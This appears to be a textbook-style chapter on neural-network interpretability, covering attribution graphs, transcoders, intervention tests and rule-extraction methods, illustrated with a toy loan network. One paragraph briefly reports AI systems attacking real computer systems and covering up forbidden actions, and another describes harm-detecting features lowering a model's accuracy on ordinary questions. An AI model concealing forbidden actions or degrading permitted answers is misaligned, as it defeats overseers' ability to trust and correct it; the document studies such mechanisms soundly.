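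The loan network's units are easy to describe; h1, for example, counts bad marks. But units in a language model are often *polysemantic*, meaning that one unit responds to many seemingly unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to *superposition*: a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it can't give each concept its own unit. Even if such a unit's contribution is correct, a reader may learn very little from it.

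### Replacing the units

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by replacing the model's units with ones that are easier to interpret. They train a *transcoder*, a second network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder has a very large number of units, but its training discourages it from using more than a few at a time. The training minimises the sum of two terms:

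loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error measures how far the transcoder's output is from the real layer's output. The sparsity penalty grows as more units become active, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The transcoder's units are called *features*. They are internal, unlike the input features that describe a loan applicant. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it and checking which output tokens it promotes.

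Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

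Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which were all prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. That is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. So Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt, with two adjustments:

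- They freeze the attention patterns at the values from the original model's run on that prompt. They do the same for normalisation, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size.
- They add *error nodes*, which supply the exact difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's output.

On that prompt, the local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

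The loan network can show what an error node does. Suppose a transcoder replaces h1 and h2 with a single feature, m = ReLU(x1 + x2), and keeps h3 as it is. Together, h1 and h2 add 1 to the score when there are one or two bad marks and nothing when there are none. No multiple of m does the same. The multiple with the smallest squared error over the eight applicants is two-thirds of m. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), m is 2 and contributes 1.33 instead of 1, so the error node has to supply −0.33:

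y = 1.33 − 0.33 − 0.4 = 0.6

### Calculating the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. The weight of an edge from a source s to a target t is:

edge from s to t = activation of s × effective weight from s to t

The effective weight adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention layers, leaving out routes through other features. In the loan example, the edge from m to the score is 2 × 0.67 = 1.33. This is the gradient-times-input product, calculated one step at a time. Freezing attention and normalisation makes these steps linear, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its incoming sum.

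Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Take an invented graph with one token, two features A and B, an error node and an output:

| Node | Share of its input from each source |
|---|---|
| Output | 0.6 from A, 0.3 from B, 0.1 from the error node |
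| A | 0.5 from B, 0.5 from the token |
| B | 1 from the token |

The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's *influence* is the total strength of all paths from it to the output:

- A has only its direct edge, so its influence is 0.6.
- B has a direct edge and a path through A, so its influence is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.
- The token reaches the output through A directly (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3) and through B (0.6 × 1 = 0.6), so its influence is 0.9.
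- The error node has an influence of 0.1.

A and B have equal total influence on the output. A's direct edge is twice as strong as B's, but B also supplies half of A's input. The token accounts for 0.9 of the output. The other 0.1 comes from an error node and stays unexplained, because an error node has no inputs to trace.

In a large graph, a single matrix calculation gives the influence of every node. If N is the matrix of scaled edges, N² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, N³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum has a short form, where I is the identity matrix:

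N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues then *prune* the graph. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for roughly 98% of what remains. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group features with similar roles into *supernodes*. For example, when the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three of the features active on "Digital" respond to that word in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the three can be grouped into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could handle every case.

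### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a "Dallas" supernode that activated a "Texas" supernode, and a "capital" supernode that activated a "say a capital" supernode. Both routes led to "say Austin". The graph therefore contained both the two-step reasoning and a shortcut that operated alongside it.

They tested this chain by intervening in the original model. After settling the labels and groups, they *inhibited* one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

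In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain that answer, because the prompt still said Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some required stronger activations.

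Attribution graphs can also reveal parallel routes to an answer. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promoted answers ending in 5, while other features promoted answers near 92. Together they produced 95. Inhibiting the features for the 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91 instead, so an explanation based on a graph may not predict the result of every intervention.

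In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced this word back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they inhibited these features and activated one for "green", the final word's probability changed only if they intervened at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

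### How well the graphs match the model

A local replacement model matches the original model's output on its own prompt by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. The loan network's transcoder gives the correct score of 0.6 for the applicant (1, 1, 1). Removing the missed payments lowers the feature m from 2 to 1 while the error node stays fixed at −0.33, so the local replacement model gives 0.67 − 0.33 − 0.4 = −0.07, an approval. The real network still gives 0.6, a refusal.

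Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses to test by intervention. They point out that some of these tests are easy to pass. Their interventions freeze the attention patterns and act through the same weights that produced the edges, so a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to appear. In the Dallas example, the weakening of "Texas" is weak evidence, while the changed answer is much stronger evidence. They also usually searched for the range of layers in which an intervention had the largest effect. Setting features to zero often didn't change the answer, probably because the transcoder had captured only part of each mechanism, so they multiplied the features by negative numbers instead.

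In broader tests on the 18-layer model, the researchers ablated each feature in the graph for 20 prompts and measured the change in the features that depended on it. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the actual effect was 0.72. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the model's output better than direct edges did, so following the indirect paths is useful.

Another test compared the effects of making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean an identical direction). The differences grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. A graph is therefore more reliable for a few consecutive steps than for a long chain.

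The error nodes show how much of an answer a graph fails to trace. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", 0.61 of the influence traced back to the prompt's tokens. The share in the invented graph above was 0.9. With a separate transcoder for each layer, it was only 0.37.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and even in those they describe only a small fraction of what the model did. The Dallas result is good evidence that this model sometimes reasons in two steps, but it doesn't show how often.

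### What the graphs leave out

The frozen attention patterns cause the most serious gap. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on the correct option but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

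Later work at Anthropic has made some progress on attention. Attention compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and the better they match, the more information moves to the current position. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku always answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that harm-detecting features on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side and reduced attention to the correct option. Inhibiting the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. An attribution graph with frozen attention would not have shown this mechanism.

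Reconstruction errors can hide just as much. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware, using scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what led to the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

Inhibition causes a different problem, because the graphs include only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the model makes up a fact about someone, the reason may be that the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph won't show them. Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they already suspect it matters. They can also compare two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and look for features active in only one of them.

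A feature can also be narrower than its label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A supernode called "say during" would be a researcher's summary of several more specific features.

### Tracing the model's own units

Transcoders take a lot of computing to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one for a model with 9 billion weights would need about 3,844 hours on an H100, an AI chip. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether transcoders are necessary. A *circuit* is the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, and most researchers believed that circuits made of ordinary units would be too large to be useful.

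Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, using sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". They measured the difference between the two verbs' logits, ranked the units by their contribution to it, and kept the highest. They then set every other unit to its average value and calculated how much of the difference survived:

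faithfulness = (circuit's difference − difference with all units ablated) / (full model's difference − difference with all units ablated)

A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model. About 200 units were enough to score close to 1, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. These circuits were as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders and reconstruct activations.

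Arora and colleagues made two changes. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the units together. They used the units' own activations instead, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant whose value is fixed by the given input. RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients, and it gave better results in almost every setting.

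Arora and colleagues averaged the contributions over 300 pairs of sentences, so the 200 units in this circuit describe how the model handles a type of sentence rather than explain one prediction. A small circuit can also be hard to understand. Ameisen and colleagues had found ordinary units substantially harder to interpret than transcoder features, even after discarding weak activations. Still, Arora and colleagues traced the city-to-capital task and found small groups of units for steps such as going from a city to its state. Changing the activations of these groups changed the model's answer, so the two-step route doesn't seem to be an artifact of the transcoder.

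### Labelling the graphs automatically

Fully labelling and grouping the nodes of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process. For every unit in a graph, it records how much each prompt token contributed to the unit's activation and how much the unit contributed to each likely next token. It then groups units with similar records, and a language model writes a description of each group. To score a description, a second model uses it to predict the recorded contributions.

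On the capitals task, ADAG found groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", much like those people had found by hand. Descriptions of the groups were scored by the correlation between predicted and actual contributions, so a description had to be specific enough to predict contributions to score well. ADAG's descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.774 on average, and human descriptions scored 0.779. For a group's effect on the output, ADAG's descriptions did better, scoring 0.812 against 0.648. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

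Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method, giving the descriptions of a graph's features to a language model, GPT-5 mini, and asking it to sort them into supernodes. They tested this on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini recovered the middle step in 97. In two of the other three, the graph contained the features for the middle step but GPT-5 mini failed to group them, and in the third the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the middle step made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made that answer more likely, including on questions that Gemma got wrong.

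A small graph cost about five cents and a large one 60 cents. At these prices, researchers can search graphs without knowing what they are looking for. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had another model pick out ten, and judged two interesting. In one, the model under study continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

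The capitals task is an easy test because the middle step is a familiar name that the annotating model could guess from the question alone. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about. The procedure also doesn't use the graph's edges, so it can identify "Texas" features, but the graph and the interventions are needed to show that those features led to "Austin".

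### Tracing an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, which generates images from text. The model starts from random noise and runs the same network four times, making the image clearer each time. Each graph explains the activation of one feature, such as a feature for red areas, at one of these steps, rather than the whole image.

The researchers tested the graphs by multiplying a feature's activation by a chosen number and looking at the finished image. A transcoder ran only in the MLP layer that contained the feature. The rest of the original model ran as usual, so its attention layers could respond to the change. This is a harder test than one with frozen attention, and anyone can see the result in the image.

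When prompted for a white stop sign, FLUX tends to generate a red one. In the graph for the red feature, features on the words "stop sign" raised its activation more than features for "white" lowered it. Mazur and colleagues generated 30 images for each of three prompts with unusual colours. Suppressing the red feature alone fixed a minority of the images, while also suppressing three text features from the graph fixed 26 to 30 of the 30 images for each prompt.

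That comparison favours the graph, because the second intervention changed four features rather than one. Mazur and colleagues therefore ran a larger test in which every method could suppress four features. Choosing the other three from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% when choosing features that were often active together with the red one. This difference was not statistically significant. However, choosing from the graph ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

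The graphs also led to a correct prediction about when the text affects the image. On average, the text accounted for 89.9% of the contributions in the first step and 5.4% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

Much of the activation of features in the image part of the network also remains untraced. Other features accounted for 46% of the activation to be explained, and error nodes accounted for 30%.

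### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has since turned much of its attention elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account had proved difficult, and by December 2026 the team was concentrating on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

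Lindsey also gives practical reasons. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking", and its written reasoning may become a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

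Some of the newer tools read a model's internal state directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be true. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presents the J++ lens, which lists the concepts a model represents at its middle layers and finds intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. On the Dallas prompt, such a tool might report "Texas", but showing that the answer depended on that concept would take an intervention, such as the swap with California.

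## Writing the trace as a chain of if-then rules

Even after pruning, an attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes, and a reader has to interpret the weight on every edge. A chain of if-then rules is easier to read because each step is a yes-or-no condition. For the loan applicant (1, 1, 1), one chain is:

- If x1 = 1, then h1 is at least 1.
- If h1 is at least 1, then the bank refuses.

Both rules hold for all eight possible applicants. Together they show a route through a hidden unit, which the simpler rule "if there are missed payments, then refuse" leaves out. Anyone can find this chain by checking the eight applicants. For a larger network, an algorithm has to choose which units to mention and where to set the thresholds, and different choices can give different chains for the same prediction.

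### Rules from inputs and outputs alone

Some methods run the network on many inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to the input-output pairs, without examining the hidden units. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction, call these methods *pedagogical*. *Decompositional* methods also fit rules to the hidden units, usually layer by layer. *Eclectic* methods examine the hidden units but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

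*Logic Rule Guided Attribution with Dynamic Ablation* (An, Lai and Han, 2022) extracts a rule for a single image, whereas most rule extraction describes a whole network. The algorithm blacks out everything outside a few circles, then moves and shrinks the circles at random, keeping a change only if the network still gives the same answer. The remaining parts form the condition of a rule such as "if these parts of the photo are present, then the class is Boston bull". For a photo that the network labelled "miniskirt", the important parts were the legs rather than the skirt. A rule like this can reveal an unexpected basis for an answer, but it has no intermediate steps.

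Ignoring the hidden units can also make the rules harder to find. Many methods find rules with a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one number. Every path through the tree gives a rule. Decision trees have trouble with XOR ("exclusive or"), where the class is 1 if exactly one of two features is high. Knowing one feature alone doesn't help predict the class, so the tree has no useful first question. But a network that has learned XOR has combined the two features in its hidden units, so a single question about a hidden unit may be enough to predict the class.

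Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on 1,000 points with ten features each, only two of which determined the class. A tree fitted to the inputs and the network's predictions produced no rules and matched the network on 53% of points, about as often as guessing would. Their method, which used the hidden layers, matched it on 91.4%.

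### Fitting rules layer by layer

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, present a system that works from the output down:

1. Run the network on the training examples and record the activations.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer. Its rules contain conditions such as "unit 0 is at most −0.372".
3. Turn each of these conditions into a new yes-or-no target, and fit a tree that predicts it from the layer below.
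4. Repeat until the conditions concern the inputs.

They demonstrate it on a small XOR network with two inputs, four units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The activations lie between −1 and 1, and the numbering of units starts at 0. Only two of the six hidden units appear in the rules:

| Input | Layer 1, unit 1 | Layer 2, unit 0 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.223 | −0.441 | 0 |
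| (0, 1) | 0.746 | −0.231 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.702 | 0.521 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.923 | −0.372 | 0 |

The top tree tests one condition, whether unit 0 of layer 2 is at most −0.372. If it is, the class is 0, and otherwise it is 1. This condition becomes the next target, and it is true for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The next tree predicts that it is true when unit 1 of layer 1 is at most 0.223 or above 0.746. Those two conditions become the next targets. The unit is at most 0.223 when both inputs are at most 0, and above 0.746 when both are above 0.

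For the input (0, 0), the chain is therefore:

- Both inputs are at most 0, so unit 1 of layer 1 is at most 0.223.
- Unit 1 of layer 1 is at most 0.223, so unit 0 of layer 2 is at most −0.372.
- Unit 0 of layer 2 is at most −0.372, so the class is 0.

Trieu and Son designed the system for global explanation, and it outputs a program that covers every input. To get a local chain, one adds the facts about a single input, runs the program and keeps the rules needed to reach the answer. The program has exactly one solution for each input. In larger programs, several top rules may apply at once, and the class with the most rules in its favour wins. A prediction can then have several chains, including some that lead to the losing class.

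*NeSyFOLD*, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), also uses a program. It turns the image filters in a network's last convolutional layer into on/off conditions and learns rules from them. For example, a rule might classify an image as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. An interpreter can then print an exact justification for each of the rule-based model's decisions, though this model may not always agree with the original network.

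#### Class 1 by default

Trieu and Son write their rules in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which "not A" means that the program can't derive A. Their rule for class 1 is:

class 1 if not (unit 0 of layer 2 is at most −0.372)

For the input (0, 1), no rule shows that unit 1 of layer 1 is at most 0.223 or above 0.746. The program therefore can't derive the condition on layer 2 that it needs to complete a chain to class 0. It concludes class 1 by default, without a chain of rules from (0, 1) to class 1.

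The tree for layer 1 also gave a direct reason, which is that the condition on layer 2 is false when unit 1 lies between 0.223 and 0.746. The algorithm leaves this rule out because it keeps only the rules that make a condition true, which makes the program shorter. In a larger program, though, an input can be assigned to class 1 simply because no lower rule covers it. The top rule would still have a "confidence" of 100%, since that number only measures how often the last step was right on the training examples.

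#### What the thresholds and units mean

Each threshold is the activation of a training example: −0.372 comes from (1, 1), 0.223 from (0, 0) and 0.746 from (0, 1). In the second layer, any threshold from −0.372 to just below −0.231 would separate the classes equally well. The thresholds therefore describe the training data rather than the points where the network changes its answer.

The choice of unit 1 is also somewhat arbitrary. Trieu and Son list the activations of all four units in the first hidden layer, and each unit separates {(0, 0), (1, 1)} from {(0, 1), (1, 0)} with two thresholds. Unit 0, for example, is −0.333 and −0.705 for the first pair and −0.932 and 0.419 for the second, so "between −0.9 and 0" would work just as well. A decision tree finds a unit that predicts the next condition, but testing whether the network depends on that unit requires interventions.

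### How closely the rules match the network

On the benchmark with ten features, Trieu and Son's best network classified 96.3% of the test points correctly, and the rules 94%. This network had one hidden layer, so its chains had only one intermediate step. On a harder version, where three features determine the class, the network scored 91.9% and the rules 83.4%. A decision tree fitted directly to the data scored 84.4% on the first task but only 52.3% on the harder one. The hidden layer clearly helped, although the rules were a good deal less accurate than the network.

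Trieu and Son measure *fidelity* by comparing these accuracies. But two systems can be right equally often and still disagree on many inputs. For explaining a prediction, the relevant measure is agreement:

fidelity by agreement = share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer

The two accuracies give only a range for this share. On the first task, the network was wrong on 3.7% of points and the rules on 6%. If the rules were wrong on every point the network got wrong, the two would disagree on 6 − 3.7 = 2.3% of points and agree on 97.7%. If they were never wrong on the same point, they would disagree on 6 + 3.7 = 9.7% and agree on 90.3%. The true agreement could be anywhere in between. On the harder task, the same calculation gives a range from 75.3% to 91.5%.

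Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues directly measured how often their rules agreed with their network. The network was right on 96.6% of points and the rules on 91.8%, and the two agreed on 91.4%. With only two classes, these averages imply that the rules were right and the network wrong on about 1.9% of points. The rules classify those points better than the network does, but they can't explain its predictions there because they lead to a different answer.

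The xDNN(ASP) algorithm may encourage this kind of disagreement. As printed, it fits the top tree to the correct classes in the training data, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues fit theirs to the network's predictions. If the network misclassifies a training example, Trieu and Son's rules may give the correct class instead of the network's. For a single prediction, one can easily check whether the program and the network give the same class, and whether the network's activations satisfy each condition in the chain.

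#### Counting features is not testing them

Trieu and Son also use the program to rank features. A feature's importance is the number of times it occurs in the rules, divided by the total occurrences of all features. In the small XOR program, each input occurs twice, so each has an importance of 50%. On the benchmark, the two features that determine the class ranked highest, as they did with SHAP.

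These percentages don't estimate statistical significance, because they involve no null hypothesis and no calculation of how often a useless feature would appear by chance. The count also depends on how the algorithm writes the rules, since splitting a rule into two narrower ones can raise the count without changing any prediction. Because the count covers the whole program, it is the same for every input.

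A similar score ranks hidden units by multiplying the number of rules that lead to a unit by the number that start from it. Only a few of the 128 units scored highly, so Trieu and Son tried a network with ten units. It reached 92.1% on the harder task, and its rules reached 82.8%, about the same as before. This suggests that the task doesn't need 128 units, but it doesn't confirm the ranking. Testing the ranking would require comparing the effects of removing high-scoring and low-scoring units.

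### Keeping the number of rules down

Trieu and Son keep the hidden conditions in their program. Earlier methods usually removed them so that the final rules would use only inputs, but removing them can produce an enormous number of rules.

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016) noted that most researchers had focused on networks with only one hidden layer. Their method, *DeepRED*, was one of the first layer-by-layer methods for networks with several. It also works from the output down, but it replaces every condition with rules about the layer below. If a rule has three conditions and each can be satisfied in four ways, DeepRED has to write out every combination, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

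*ECLAIRE*, a method by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, avoids this multiplication. For each hidden layer, it fits rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. For each rule, it then fits one tree that predicts directly from the inputs whether all the rule's conditions hold. Finally, it combines the rules from all the layers into one set. On the XOR benchmark, ECLAIRE produced 87 rules on average in about 4 seconds. An updated version of DeepRED produced about 9,150 in 391 seconds and agreed with the network less often, on 88.1% of points.

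ECLAIRE uses the hidden layers to find its rules, but the final rules go straight from inputs to a class, which is a drawback for tracing a prediction. xDNN(ASP) avoids the explosion differently, by naming each hidden condition so that other rules can refer to it. The program then grows only in proportion to the network, and it keeps the chain through the hidden layers. Trieu and Son acknowledge that a program for a large network could still be too long for anyone to read in full.

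Using the hidden layers doesn't always help. ECLAIRE did better than the input-output tree on two breast cancer tasks and two particle physics tasks, though sometimes by very little. On a task whose classes were the 26 letters of the alphabet, it agreed with the network on only 55.7% of examples, against 60.3% for the input-output tree. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with so many classes, too few examples satisfy each hidden condition for a tree to learn it well. When ECLAIRE also fit rules directly to the inputs, its agreement rose to 64.7%, which is still a poor basis for explaining a network that is right 95% of the time.

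Making each rule more expressive can also reduce the number of rules needed. An *M-of-N rule* applies when at least M of its N conditions hold. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) extracts such rules layer by layer. It sorts the inputs to a unit by the size of their weights, tries different values of M and N, and balances the rule's error against its complexity. In the loan network, a single 1-of-2 rule describes h1: if at least one of the two bad marks is present, then h1 is at least 1.

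### Rules between groups of units

Decision trees pick out individual units, but a network may spread a concept over several. *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) presents ExplaiNN, an algorithm that looks for rules between sets of units in different layers. It first reduces every activation to on or off. A rule X → Y means that the units in Y are usually on when those in X are on, though the algorithm can allow for some of these units to be off.

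The number of possible rules is huge, so ExplaiNN uses the principle of *minimum description length*, which favors the set of rules that gives the shortest total description of the rules and the data together. In the loan network, for example, the unit h1 is on for six of the eight applicants. There are 28 ways to choose six out of eight, so recording which six takes log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits. But the bank refuses exactly those six applicants, so given the refusals and the rule "refusal → h1 on", no further bits are needed.

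The rule "refusal → h2 on" saves much less. The unit h2 is on for two of the eight applicants, and recording which two also takes 4.8 bits. Knowing that both are among the six refusals leaves 15 possible pairs, so recording the pair takes 3.9 bits. Stating a rule takes bits too, and with only eight applicants even the rule for h1 would take more bits to state than it saves. With more data, the savings grow much faster than the number of bits needed to state the rule.

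Fischer and colleagues applied ExplaiNN to VGG-S, a network that classifies photos. One rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five units in a late layer. Images generated to activate all five units together showed the typical face of these breeds, while images for the individual units showed little that was recognisable. They built chains from the class back to the image filters by using the units on the right of one rule as the starting point for the next. A chain for another group of breeds suggested that the network had learned to associate those breeds with side views.

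These chains run in the opposite direction to the network's computation. "If the class is pug, then these units are usually on" doesn't imply that having those units on is enough for the network to predict pug. The units do seem to matter, since zeroing their weights into a class lowered accuracy on that class much more than zeroing random weights. But an ExplaiNN chain describes what usually happens across many photos, so explaining one photo requires checking which of the chain's rules hold for it. ExplaiNN found between a few hundred and 3,000 rules for each pair of layers.

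### Rules from one chosen layer

*NeuroLogic*, from Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, avoids working through every layer. A researcher chooses one layer, and the algorithm looks for units that separate a class from the others. For each unit, it tries different thresholds t and calculates the *purity*:

purity = share of the class with an activation of at least t + share of the other inputs with an activation below t

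A purity of 2 means perfect separation, and a purity of 1 is no better than chance. For the class "refuse" in the loan network, with a threshold of 1:

| Unit | Refused applicants at or above 1 | Approved applicants below 1 | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 1.33 |
| h3 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 |

NeuroLogic would therefore pick "h1 is at least 1", the middle step of the chain at the start of this section. In larger networks, it keeps several units per class, records which combinations of conditions occur, and uses a decision tree to shorten the resulting rule. It then links each condition to the inputs. On the XOR benchmark, NeuroLogic produced about 11 rules, which matched the network on 90.3% of points. ECLAIRE's match was slightly higher, but it used 87 rules.

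Geng and colleagues also applied it to a version of DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million weights, that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules based on the last of its six layers were right on 80.58% of tweets, and the model was right on 80.59%. Again, these accuracies don't establish how often the rules and the model agreed. Both were wrong on about 19.4% of tweets, so they could agree on anywhere from about 61% of them to nearly all.

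The conditions still concern hidden units, which mean little to a reader. To connect them to words, Geng and colleagues masked a word in a tweet and checked whether a condition switched from true to false. For sadness, the most important rule in the first two layers depended mostly on common words such as "the" and "I". In the last layer, it depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". This links a word to a hidden condition, and that condition to a class, in a short chain.

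The link to words appears to be the weaker part of the chain. NeuroLogic's words identified sad tweets with an F1 score of 0.499, where 1 is perfect. This was much better than a standard emotion dictionary, which included words like "terrorism" and "feeling" and scored 0.297. But NeuroLogic's words still leave out a lot of what the model uses.

### Two chains for the same refusal

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) also fits a decision tree to one hidden layer, but it can extend a rule down to a particular input. It starts with all the input's values, which guarantee the hidden condition. It then removes one value at a time and uses a *solver*, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, to check whether the remaining values still guarantee the condition. If they do, the value stays out. When no more values can be removed, those that remain form a minimal explanation.

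For the loan applicant (1, 1, 1) and the condition "h1 is at least 1", the procedure could go like this:

- Remove x3 = 1. The other two values still guarantee the condition, because h1 doesn't depend on x3.
- Remove x2 = 1. The missed payments alone make h1 at least 1.
- Try to remove x1 = 1. Nothing is left to guarantee the condition, so x1 = 1 has to stay.

The result is the chain "x1 = 1, so h1 is at least 1, so refusal". But if the procedure removes x1 before x2, it ends with "x2 = 1, so h1 is at least 1, so refusal". Both chains are true, equally short and pass through the same hidden unit, and which one the applicant sees depends only on the order of removal.

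A decision tree has the same problem. The two bad marks predict "h1 is at least 1" equally well, but the tree can only split on one of them first. If it starts with missed payments, it produces the rules "if x1 = 1, then h1 is at least 1" and "if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, then h1 is at least 1". Only the first rule applies to the applicant, so the explanation omits the high debt.

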